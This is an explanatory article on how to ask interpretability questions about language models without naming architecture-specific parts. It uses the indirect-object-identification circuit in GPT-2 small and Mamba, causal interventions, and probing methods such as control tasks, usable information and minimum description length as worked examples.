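# Asking questions about AI model internals that do not depend on architecture

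## What it means to ask about a model's internals without naming its parts

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A component-level question is about a named part of a network, such as what makes a particular neuron active. Which parts a network has depends on its architecture, meaning the operations its designers chose and how they connected them. An architecture-agnostic question is also about the model's internals, but it mentions no part specific to one design. It can instead be about function, such as whether the network's internal state carries the information that a name has occurred twice in a sentence. Researchers can therefore ask the same question about networks built in quite different ways.

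Both kinds of question are needed because nobody writes the procedure a network follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

### What a network computes

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then transforms these vectors in a series of layers. A typical step multiplies a vector by a table of weights, adds some constants and passes each resulting number through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number the function returns is the output of one neuron. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, while the activations, the internal numbers the network computes as it runs,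 change with each input. Finally, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Most current AI assistants are transformers. In a transformer every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. If h is the residual stream after a given layer, the update is:

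h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) contains the neurons and works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing itself. The paper also points out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Individual numbers in the stream therefore have no special significance,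 and a researcher looking for meaning there has to look at directions instead.

### Directions, probes and interventions

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of possible activations along which researchers think some concept varies. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations, in the simplest case along single directions. Where it holds, a researcher can measure a concept by projecting an activation onto the concept's direction, and strengthen or weaken the concept by adding or subtracting that direction.

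*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which linear directions are the best description of all concepts, from a weak version that covers only some. It finds substantial support for the weak version and several counterexamples to the strong one, and treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

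Researchers in this area often use probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from activations. A linear probe computes Wh + b, where h is the activation and W and b are learned from labelled examples. An intervention changes the internal state during a run so that the researcher can see what happens to the output. It may be an ablation, which replaces part of the state with zero or an average value, or an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the state with the same part from a run on another input.

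Steering is an intervention that adds a direction to a model's activations. For example, to make a model less likely to give in when a user pushes back, researchers run it on pairs of texts, one in which the writer stands by an assessment and one in which the writer abandons it. They record the activations at the last token, average the differences, and add the resulting vector at one layer while the model generates its answer.

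A sparse autoencoder serves a different purpose, because the researcher does not have to name a concept beforehand. It is a network trained to rewrite an activation h as Dz, where D is a large learned dictionary of directions and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. In the standard form, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z:

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

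The few dictionary entries active on a given input are that input's features. Somebody still has to work out what each feature stands for, and Barez and colleagues caution that many features may play no causal part in the model's computation.

### Three functional questions and a running example

These ideas can be tried on the indirect object identification task, in which a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the task in GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model scored the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time. The task has stayed in use partly because the right answer is a single token and the names, places and objects vary in a controlled way, as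 *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains.

*What information does the model represent?* For this task, one might ask whether the activations at the final word carry information about whether the first or second name is repeated. A researcher collects activations from many such sentences, labels them by which name is repeated, and trains a probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information can be decoded at that point, but it may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later steps.

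To find out what information a model uses, the researcher has to intervene. Suppose the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", and the researcher replaces part of its state with its state on "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the drink to". If the preferred answer changes from "Mary" to "John", the output depends on something in the replaced part. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the same information may reach the output by another route. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, other heads copied it instead.

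The answer to *What computation does the model perform?* is a procedure. Wang and colleagues propose one with three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output what remains. They also describe the task by a different rule, which is to output the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The two procedures agree on every sentence in the task but differ on some others. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, so John gave the drink to", both names occur twice, so the three-step procedure outputs nothing, while the clause rule gives "Mary".

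In the three-step procedure, the model might mark the repeated name by its identity (John) or by its position (the first name in the sentence). In an ordinary run, both always point to the same word. A researcher can separate them by bringing in the state from "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the repeated name is the same but its position is different. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports a regression that predicts the difference between the two names' scores as 2.31 times a position signal plus 0.99 times a token signal. This suggests that both kinds of marking contribute, and that position contributes more.

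None of these three questions mentions attention heads, although the best-known answer to the last one is stated in terms of them. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Working backwards from the output, they replaced what one head passes on with what it passes on for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the preference for the correct name fell. In their account, "duplicate token heads" mark the position of the repeated name. "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it shifts the attention of the "name mover heads" away from John. The name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

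### Why the parts are a poor place to anchor a question

Anyone who asks which attention heads identify the indirect object is assuming that the model is a transformer. The question can't be asked of Mamba, which has no attention heads. Mamba is a state-space model, a type of network that updates a fixed-size state at each token instead of attending to all earlier tokens. It can still do the task. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) reports about 96% accuracy for a version with 370 million parameters. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), that model shifts the names one position forward by convolution and performs the key computation in the hidden state of its 39th layer. Experiments are needed to show how far findings about one architecture hold for the other.

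Other designs raise different problems. The recurrent networks that preceded transformers also carry a state from token to token. Convolutional networks, common in vision, are built from filters and pooling operations. Mixture-of-experts models keep the attention heads and the residual stream but replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, from 8 to 256 or more, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues note that intervening at one layer of these models can change which experts the router selects in later layers, which makes the intervention's direct effect hard to separate from the effect of the rerouting.

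Even in an ordinary transformer, the named parts may be the wrong units. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over more than one layer. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish between two approaches, one that starts with components and looks for their roles, and another that starts with a role and looks for components that fill it. Architecture-agnostic questions are closer to the second approach, though a researcher can show that a model uses some piece of information without assigning it to a component.

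### Architecture-agnostic does not mean black-box

"Agnostic" has another use that is easy to confuse with this one. *A case for model agnostic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, uses "model agnostic" only for methods that treat the model as a black box. These methods vary the input and observe the output. They need no activations and assume nothing about the design, so the system inside could be a set of water-filled pipes or a person with a list of instructions. The motive was a worry that a future architecture would make current interpretability work irrelevant.

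One commenter objected to the definition, arguing that a method can apply to new architectures without being black-box. The commenter added that the methods alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended, will need are the ones that look inside the model and still generalise. Someone replied that anyone who looks inside a model must believe its structure contains something specific, and so is no longer agnostic about the choice of model. Another participant saw little value in maximal generality, because one can view any model as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and it is very hard to say anything useful about Turing machines in general.

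Looking inside a model does always require an assumption, but some assumptions are much stronger than others. A probe requires a network with intermediate states that researchers can record as vectors, and an interchange intervention requires that they can also overwrite those states. Steering along a direction also assumes linearity, and studying attention heads requires a model that uses attention. Transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models all meet the first two conditions, but the person with the list of instructions does not.

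Studying only a model's inputs and outputs also has limits. On ordinary John-and-Mary sentences, a model gives the same answer whether it marks the repeated name by identity or by position, so comparing outputs on those sentences cannot show which method it uses. The same problem arises on a larger scale in safety because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models can behave identically in testing but compute their answers in very different ways.

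### What a question loses when it names no part

The most serious drawback of not naming parts is that claims become harder to falsify. A critic can test a claim about 26 specific heads by disabling them and checking whether the predicted change follows. Wang and colleagues tested whether their set of heads could do the task alone, whether it left out any that mattered and whether it included any that did not, and the set failed the hardest of these tests. A claim that a model "somehow" carries out a procedure leaves open where to look and how to translate the activations into the procedure's terms. With enough freedom in the translation, the claim can become empty. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues in which a sufficiently complex mapping matches even a randomly initialised network to a chosen algorithm.

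Editing raises a different difficulty, because changing a model's weights requires knowing which ones to change. Removing one capability without harming others may require locating the components or the region of activation space that encode it. Sometimes it is enough to know a direction in activation space, as steering shows, and even an exact location does not guarantee control.

Functional descriptions can also leave out details that someone would want to act on. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the score of the correct name, and they speculate that these heads hedge against confident mistakes. The three-step procedure gives no reason to expect such heads, but an engineer trying to explain why the model isn't more confident in "Mary" would want to know about them.

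Leaving the parts unnamed makes a question harder to answer in some ways and easier in others. The John-and-Mary sentence has 14 tokens, which in GPT-2 small gives 168 residual-stream vectors, counting one per token after each layer, and a question that names no part doesn't narrow down which of them to examine. The search is far bigger in a large model with a long input. However, a simple probe takes little computation to train and run even on a big model, whereas tracing a full circuit of components can, according to Barez and colleagues, require more computation than is practical for the most capable systems.

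## How to restate a question about components as a question about function

Most published findings about model internals name components, so a researcher who wants a question that will still apply when the architecture changes often starts by rewriting one of these findings. Deleting the words "attention head" from a claim only makes it vaguer, so a useful restatement also needs enough detail to be tested.

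### The procedure

Take the claim that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small stop the model from answering "John". A researcher can restate it in five steps:

1. Replace the named part with the variable that researchers think it carries. Here the variable is the position of the repeated name.
2. Say which inputs set the variable and which outputs depend on it. The order of the names in the first clause sets it, and the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" depends on it.
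3. Name an intervention and a result that would refute the claim. If researchers bring in the variable's value from a sentence with the names in the other order, the preference for "Mary" should shrink or reverse. If it doesn't, either the claim is wrong or the variable is somewhere else.
4. State the range of inputs, such as sentences with two names that are each a single token.
5. List the access to the model that the claim still assumes. In this case researchers must be able to record and overwrite the internal state partway through a run.

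The first two steps amount to writing a small causal model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables with their possible values, plus a rule for each variable that computes it from others. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) gives a causal model for the John-and-Mary task that makes no reference to attention. The model's first variable records whether the subject, John, is the first name in the sentence, and the next step uses that value to pick out the other name.

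For the third step, *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) recommends asking how likely a method is to show that a mechanism is absent when it is absent. It adds that a hypothesis should at least make predictions that differ from those that hold for an untrained model. The comparison sentence also matters because, as *MIB* points out, it largely defines the task. If researchers replace one of the names with a random one, they measure whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

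Researchers often leave the fifth step unstated, although their access to the model limits what they can find out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, two accounts of a network may differ only in what they predict for an intervention that the researcher cannot carry out.

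### The GPT-2 small circuit without its heads

The attention heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 have three main roles: finding the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other name. Each role can be described without mentioning the heads, but the description then leaves something out.

In the original account, duplicate token heads look back from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position. The restated claim is that once the model has read the second "John", its state carries a variable for where the first one was. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the output of the relevant heads with their output on sentences where the repeated name was in the other position. This reduced the preference for the correct name by at least 88% as much as intervening on the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the repeated name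 but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% of that size. The variable at this stage therefore holds the name's position and very little about its identity.

The restated claim leaves out that two kinds of head supply this signal. Two duplicate token heads attend to the earlier "John", while two induction heads attend to the word after it. Researchers already knew that induction heads help to continue repeated patterns by predicting [B] after [A][B] … [A]. Anyone planning to remove the induction heads would want to know that they serve both functions.

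For the second role, suppression, the restated claim is that the state at the final word carries a marker for the repeated name, and that this marker lowers that name's score relative to the other name's. To separate the effect of the name's position from that of its identity, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on sentences in which the position, the identity or both had changed. The table gives the correct name's average lead in logits, which is negative where the wrong name leads.

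| | Identity unchanged | Identity replaced by an unrelated name | Identity switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position unchanged | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Position reversed | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

Position alone predicts which name leads in all six cases. A causal model with a single yes-or-no variable for position therefore gives the right answer on average, but it does not predict the size of the preference, which also depends on identity.

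"Position" needs a more careful definition. When Wang and colleagues took the signal from sentences with a longer opening, the lead hardly changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after), so the marker does not seem to record absolute position. It could still record either the order of the names or how many words back a name is. Sentences with extra words between the names and the second clause could help separate these, because they change the distance but not the order.

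The restatement also omits how the suppression works. In the circuit, the signal redirects the attention of later heads, but a model that subtracted something from the score of "John" would fit the restated claim just as well. Someone testing the restated claim on an unfamiliar model must first find the variable. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* describes a search of this kind in GPT-2 small that learned a single direction for the position variable and tried seven locations. The "illusion" in the title refers to a warning in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that changing a direction can alter the output by activating a route the model does not normally use.

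The third role is copying. Restated, the claim is that the model raises the score of the remaining name, whatever it is. Researchers can test this with names that were not used to develop the claim, and *MIB* keeps a private test set of this kind. Wang and colleagues tested the name mover heads more directly, by calculating what each would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

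Here the restatement hides the redundancy described earlier. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads, other heads took over and the correct name's lead fell by only 5%. "The model copies the remaining name" is true before and after this change, so a researcher who tracked only that claim would not notice the change.

Together, the three restated claims also sound more complete than the evidence behind them. Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads and did not work out what the MLPs contribute, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first are disabled. "GPT-2 small finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other" sounds like it describes the whole model, while the original wording at least made clear which parts the researchers had examined.

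The inputs were also narrow in range, since every name came from a list of 100 English first names. Wang and colleagues tested sentences with extra text that made both names occur twice, where the three-step procedure and the clause rule disagree. GPT-2 small followed neither, and preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra text repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

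### Matching the question to the evidence

A restated question still needs the right kind of experiment. Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning. The lowest level, association, concerns whether two things vary together. The next, intervention, concerns what happens when someone changes one of them. The highest, counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

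The main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a probe can predict refusal from the activations at some layer, information about refusal can be decoded there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. A counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards.

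Applied to the John-and-Mary task, the hierarchy gives the following requirements.

| Question | Level | Evidence needed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state carry the position of the repeated name? | Association | A probe that succeeds on new sentences | Whether the model uses the information |
| Does the answer depend on that information? | Intervention | The average change in the answer when researchers replace the information | Whether other routes exist, and whether the effect holds for other kinds of sentence |
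| Would the model have answered "John" to this particular sentence if the position marker had been different? | Counterfactual | A rerun of that sentence with the marker changed, and a statement of what else stays fixed | What would happen with other sentences |
| Which procedure does the model follow? | At least intervention | Interventions on each proposed variable, separately and together, and tests of rival procedures | Rivals that nobody has tested |

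The first row avoids the word "represents" because, on Joshi and colleagues' reading, that word already claims more than a successful probe can support.

For the last row, an experiment can be at the right level of the hierarchy and still fit several answers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports cases where several algorithms matched the same network under intervention, and where one algorithm matched several parts of it.

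Joshi and colleagues say that most counterfactual claims in interpretability rest on interventional evidence, because swapping activations does not come with a model of what else should stay fixed. This seems too strict in one respect. Researchers can rerun a network on the same input, and if they turn off random sampling, there are no unknown outside factors to infer. But they still have to choose what stays fixed, and that choice can change the result. Wang and colleagues found a large effect when they altered only what a name mover head passes directly to the output and held the other heads at their original values, but the effect almost disappeared when they disabled the name movers and let later heads respond. The question "Would the model still have preferred Mary without these heads?" therefore has no definite answer until someone says which situation they mean.

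Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the level of evidence each method provides with the level implied by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They found that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how one reads the verbs. They attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. Even so, the problem matters when restating a claim about a component, because the restatement usually replaces the name of a part with such a verb.

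### Why a question about function might last

The argument for restating questions this way comes largely from the philosophy of mind. Multiple realizability is the idea that very different mechanisms can perform the same function, as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used it to argue that psychology has its own explanations, which do not reduce to facts about neurons. Geiger and colleagues list both among the writers who held that scientists would still be far from a good explanation of thought even if they could record and alter any neural activity.

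Transformers continue repeated patterns with the induction heads described above, and Mamba continues them too, although it has no attention heads. *Towards Universality* (2024) traced the behaviour in a Mamba model mainly to the state-space part of layer 17, where information about [B] enters the state one token after [B]. Mechanisms can also vary within one architecture. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the same high-level interpretation can apply to many different settings of the weights.

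Multiple realizability gives more reason to expect questions to carry over to new models than to expect answers to. A new model might mark the repeated name by identity alone, in which case the old question would still make sense but the old answer would be wrong. Whether a question carries over also depends on how detailed it is. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and an actual run of Adam also needs a learning rate. Each added detail narrows the set of systems that fit the description. "Does the model predict the next word?" will apply to many future models, but researchers will learn very little about any of them from the answer.

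### The objection that the mechanism was the point

Someone could accept all this and still object that the aim of interpretability was to explain the mechanism, so a question that leaves the mechanism out changes the subject. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) can be used to support this objection. It describes a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a system's parts, how they affect one another and how they are organised, and contrasts this with merely redescribing the phenomenon.

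The objection applies to some functional claims, such as "GPT-2 small outputs the name that is not the subject of the last clause", which only describes behaviour. It doesn't apply to the claim that the model marks the repeated name by position, because that claim proposes an intermediate step that might not have existed, and the interventions on the S-inhibition heads could have produced evidence against it.

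Naming parts does not guarantee an explanation either. One of Millière and Buckner's examples of empty redescription is that a language model performs matrix multiplication, which is about as low-level as a description can get. Vilas and colleagues similarly criticise studies that find which component affects a behaviour without working out what the component does. Millière and Buckner also describe mechanisms in neuroscience at several levels, from molecules up to memory and reasoning, so their account leaves room for a mechanism whose parts are steps in a procedure. The objection does show that a functional answer is incomplete until someone connects it to the network that carries it out.

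Vilas and colleagues propose a way to make that connection. They describe four levels of explanation, adapted from cognitive neuroscience, and illustrate them with factual recall:

- The computational level states the task. Given a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital of", the model has to supply the missing attribute, Paris.
- The algorithmic level gives the steps. In one candidate, the model raises the scores of attributes associated with the subject and of attributes associated with the relation, combines the scores and chooses the highest.
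- The third level covers the basic operations from which the steps are built. Here one possibility is a memory in which a pattern in the input (the key) brings up associated information (the value).
- The implementation level says which parts of the network perform those operations, for instance the MLP layers.

An account at one level should limit what researchers accept at the others. Vilas and colleagues cite research on speech, where scientists had long known which brain circuits were involved but understood each structure's role better only after proposing the computational steps. Conversely, in the John-and-Mary research, studying components clarified the function. Wang and colleagues arrived at the distinction between position and identity by asking what the S-inhibition heads were passing on, and researchers can now ask about that distinction in any model. Wang and colleagues also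 designed the sentences with two repeated names because the circuit suggested that the model relied on detecting duplicates, though they concede that someone could have found those sentences without knowing the circuit.

This suggests that researchers often find a good functional question by studying components. Giving a full account at all four levels is difficult in one study, and Vilas and colleagues accept that partial accounts are useful as long as they could eventually fit into a complete one.

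### Assumptions that neutral wording can hide

A question can avoid naming any head or layer and still assume a particular design. "Does the residual stream at the last word carry the position of the repeated name?" has an answer only for models with a residual stream. Changing "residual stream" to "internal state" makes the question more general, but the new question still assumes that the model has a distinct state at each word and that the position is available in the state at the last word.

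Researchers can look for such assumptions by trying the question on a different kind of model. Mamba is a less demanding test than it first appears. It has no attention, but its layers add their outputs to a residual stream just as a transformer's layers do. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* relies on this in order to alter a single connection between two layers. To change only what layer i contributes to the input of layer j, the calculation is:

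new input to j = old input to j − output of i + output of i on the comparison sentence

The subtraction works because the residual stream is a sum. Researchers would need another method for a network whose layers overwrote the state instead of adding to it. The method's success in Mamba shows that it can work without attention, but is not evidence about networks without a residual stream.

The same study also includes a question whose wording carries over well between architectures: in which layers does information pass from one token to another? This happens in the attention heads of a transformer and in the convolution and state-space part of Mamba. The question makes sense for both, although it assumes that the model has layers and tokens.

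A question can also assume that a network divides up its work in a particular way. Researchers studying factual recall in transformers have found internal states that matter at an early stage of processing but not at a late one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) looked for the same pattern in Mamba by restoring one internal state at a time, and found no state with a strong effect at the early stage alone. Asking "where is the early recall step?" in Mamba therefore assumes a separation that this method did not reveal.

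Even formal definitions can be limited to a single architecture. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent when the same set of networks could implement them, but it compares only implementations that share an architecture. Researchers therefore can't use this definition to determine whether a transformer and a state-space model implement the same procedure.

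Removing every assumption about architecture would not be an improvement, however. Vilas and colleagues note that a given architecture cannot compute some functions, and that researchers who ignore this may propose explanations that rely on computations the network cannot perform. For example, a model with a fixed-size state cannot keep an exact record of an unlimited list of names, so asking where it stores that record would make no sense.

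## Decoding studies of what information a model represents

Probes are the usual way to test whether a model represents some piece of information. The best-known work on what probes can show dates from 2019 and 2020 and concerns two language models: ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. Both models are now mostly of historical interest, but the problems this work raised affect probes on any network, and researchers were still working on them in 2025 and 2026.

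### How researchers train a probe

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well a linear probe could decode parts of speech from ELMo's activations. They ran ELMo, with its weights fixed, on 39,832 sentences in which each word was labeled with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. They then trained the probe to predict each word's tag from its activation at one layer. On sentences outside the training set, the probe predicted the correct tag for 97.2% of words.

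A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline before we can conclude that ELMo represents parts of speech. One baseline is the share of words with the most common label. In the BERT experiments described below, a probe for named entities, such as people and places, was right for 93.5% of words, but it could have scored 86.1% by ignoring the activations and always choosing the most common label. Another baseline is an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors, put an untrained recurrent network on top of them and trained the same kind of probe on the result. This probe scored 96.3%, less than a point below the probe on the trained ELMo.

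### Probes that learn the task themselves

Scores can be this high partly because a probe is itself a trained model. If the word at a given position is easy to identify from the activations, the probe can memorise the usual tag for each word.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined:

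selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains a tenth of a point in accuracy on the real task but loses most of its selectivity. Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get some of their accuracy from recognising individual words, which is easier there.

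Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to this remedy, arguing that remembering words is part of knowing a language, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. They add that control tasks remove ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one control tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

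Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to a different shortcut. Its probes use an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching in that state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between state and label.

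All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average gain in AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, although a control like this only rules out the shortcut it was designed to test.

### Activations hold no more information than the input

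Pimentel and colleagues also tried to say exactly what a probe measures. They proposed mutual information, the amount by which the activations R reduce uncertainty about a property T, such as a word's tag:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the activations, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. On average, an imperfect probe overstates the remaining uncertainty, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe that "learns the task" and activations that encode the property.

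The definition has an awkward consequence, which follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about anything else. For a sentence S, the argument is:

1. BERT computes its activations from the sentence alone, so I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S).
2. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; BERT(S)).
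3. The two quantities are therefore equal.

BERT's activations thus contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned. Pimentel and colleagues stress that the proof is not specific to BERT and works equally well for a recurrent network, or for an untrained network whose activations differ from sentence to sentence. In the John-and-Mary task, the words already determine which name occurs twice, so any network that preserves its input would count as representing the answer.

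The assumption in step 2 is mild for real-valued vectors, but it ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. With finite precision, a state-space model's fixed-size state can take only finitely many values, so the assumption would fail on a long enough text, although step 1 would still hold.

Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. BERT reduced uncertainty more than fastText in only five languages, and in Turkish it reduced it less, by 4.2% of the initial uncertainty. But a BERT vector cannot contain less information about the tag than a fastText vector, because one can work out the word, and therefore its fastText vector, from the BERT vector. The probes had too little data to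 extract all the information. Even these estimates therefore depended on what a particular decoder could learn, and Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers needed a precise definition of "ease of extraction".

### Putting the decoder into the question

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one such definition. They start from intercepted messages in code, which contain the sender's plans in Shannon's sense but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. Their measure therefore includes a set V of the predictors that the observer may use:

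H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average value of −log₂ f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the correct value y given x. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, I_V measures how much information about y a linear probe can extract from the activations.

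A small version of the John-and-Mary task shows the difference. Let a = 1 if John is named first and 0 if Mary is, and let b = 1 if John is the subject of the second clause and 0 if Mary is. All four combinations are equally common. The property to decode is whether the repeated name came first, which is true exactly when a = b.

| What the state contains | Information for an unrestricted decoder | Information for a linear probe |
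|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| a, b, a × b | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A linear probe given only a and b can do no better than a coin toss. Whatever its weights, its scores for the two cases where a = b add up to the same total as its scores for the two cases where a ≠ b, so it cannot favour one pair over the other. If the probe is also given the product ab, it can compute 1 − a − b + 2ab, which is 1 when a = b and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute the product as max(0, a + b − 1). The network has added no information, but it has made the information readable by a simple decoder. This is close to what people usually mean when they say that a network has come to represent something.

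Xu and colleagues describe cases where processing increases usable information as violations of the data-processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) says the inequality still holds because existing information has only become more usable. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality holds for Shannon information but not for usable information.

The definition does not specify which predictors belong in V, and the right choice depends on the purpose. A developer building a monitor can allow any decoder that is practical to run. If the question is what information the model itself could use, V should contain roughly the functions that the later layers can compute. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that alignment maps, which translate activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, face the same trade-off between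 complexity and accuracy.

Another approach is to allow a powerful probe but count the effort it needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the version they call online coding, she sends a first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is:

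description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

Suppose a probe predicts 1,000 yes-or-no labels. It guesses with even odds for the first 100, then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. The first 100 labels take one bit each to encode, and the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If the probe needs 500 examples to become equally good, the total is about 576 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the shorter code shows that the property was easier to extract.

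The same contrast appears with real data. On ELMo's first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for control tags, while the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the control tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real tags. In another part-of-speech test, description length also separated trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy did. The description lengths were 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the untrained one, while the accuracies were 97.8% and 95.7%. The result depends on the type of probe and the training procedure that Alice and Bob agree on, although Voita and Titov found the same ordering of real and control tasks in all ten probe settings they tried.

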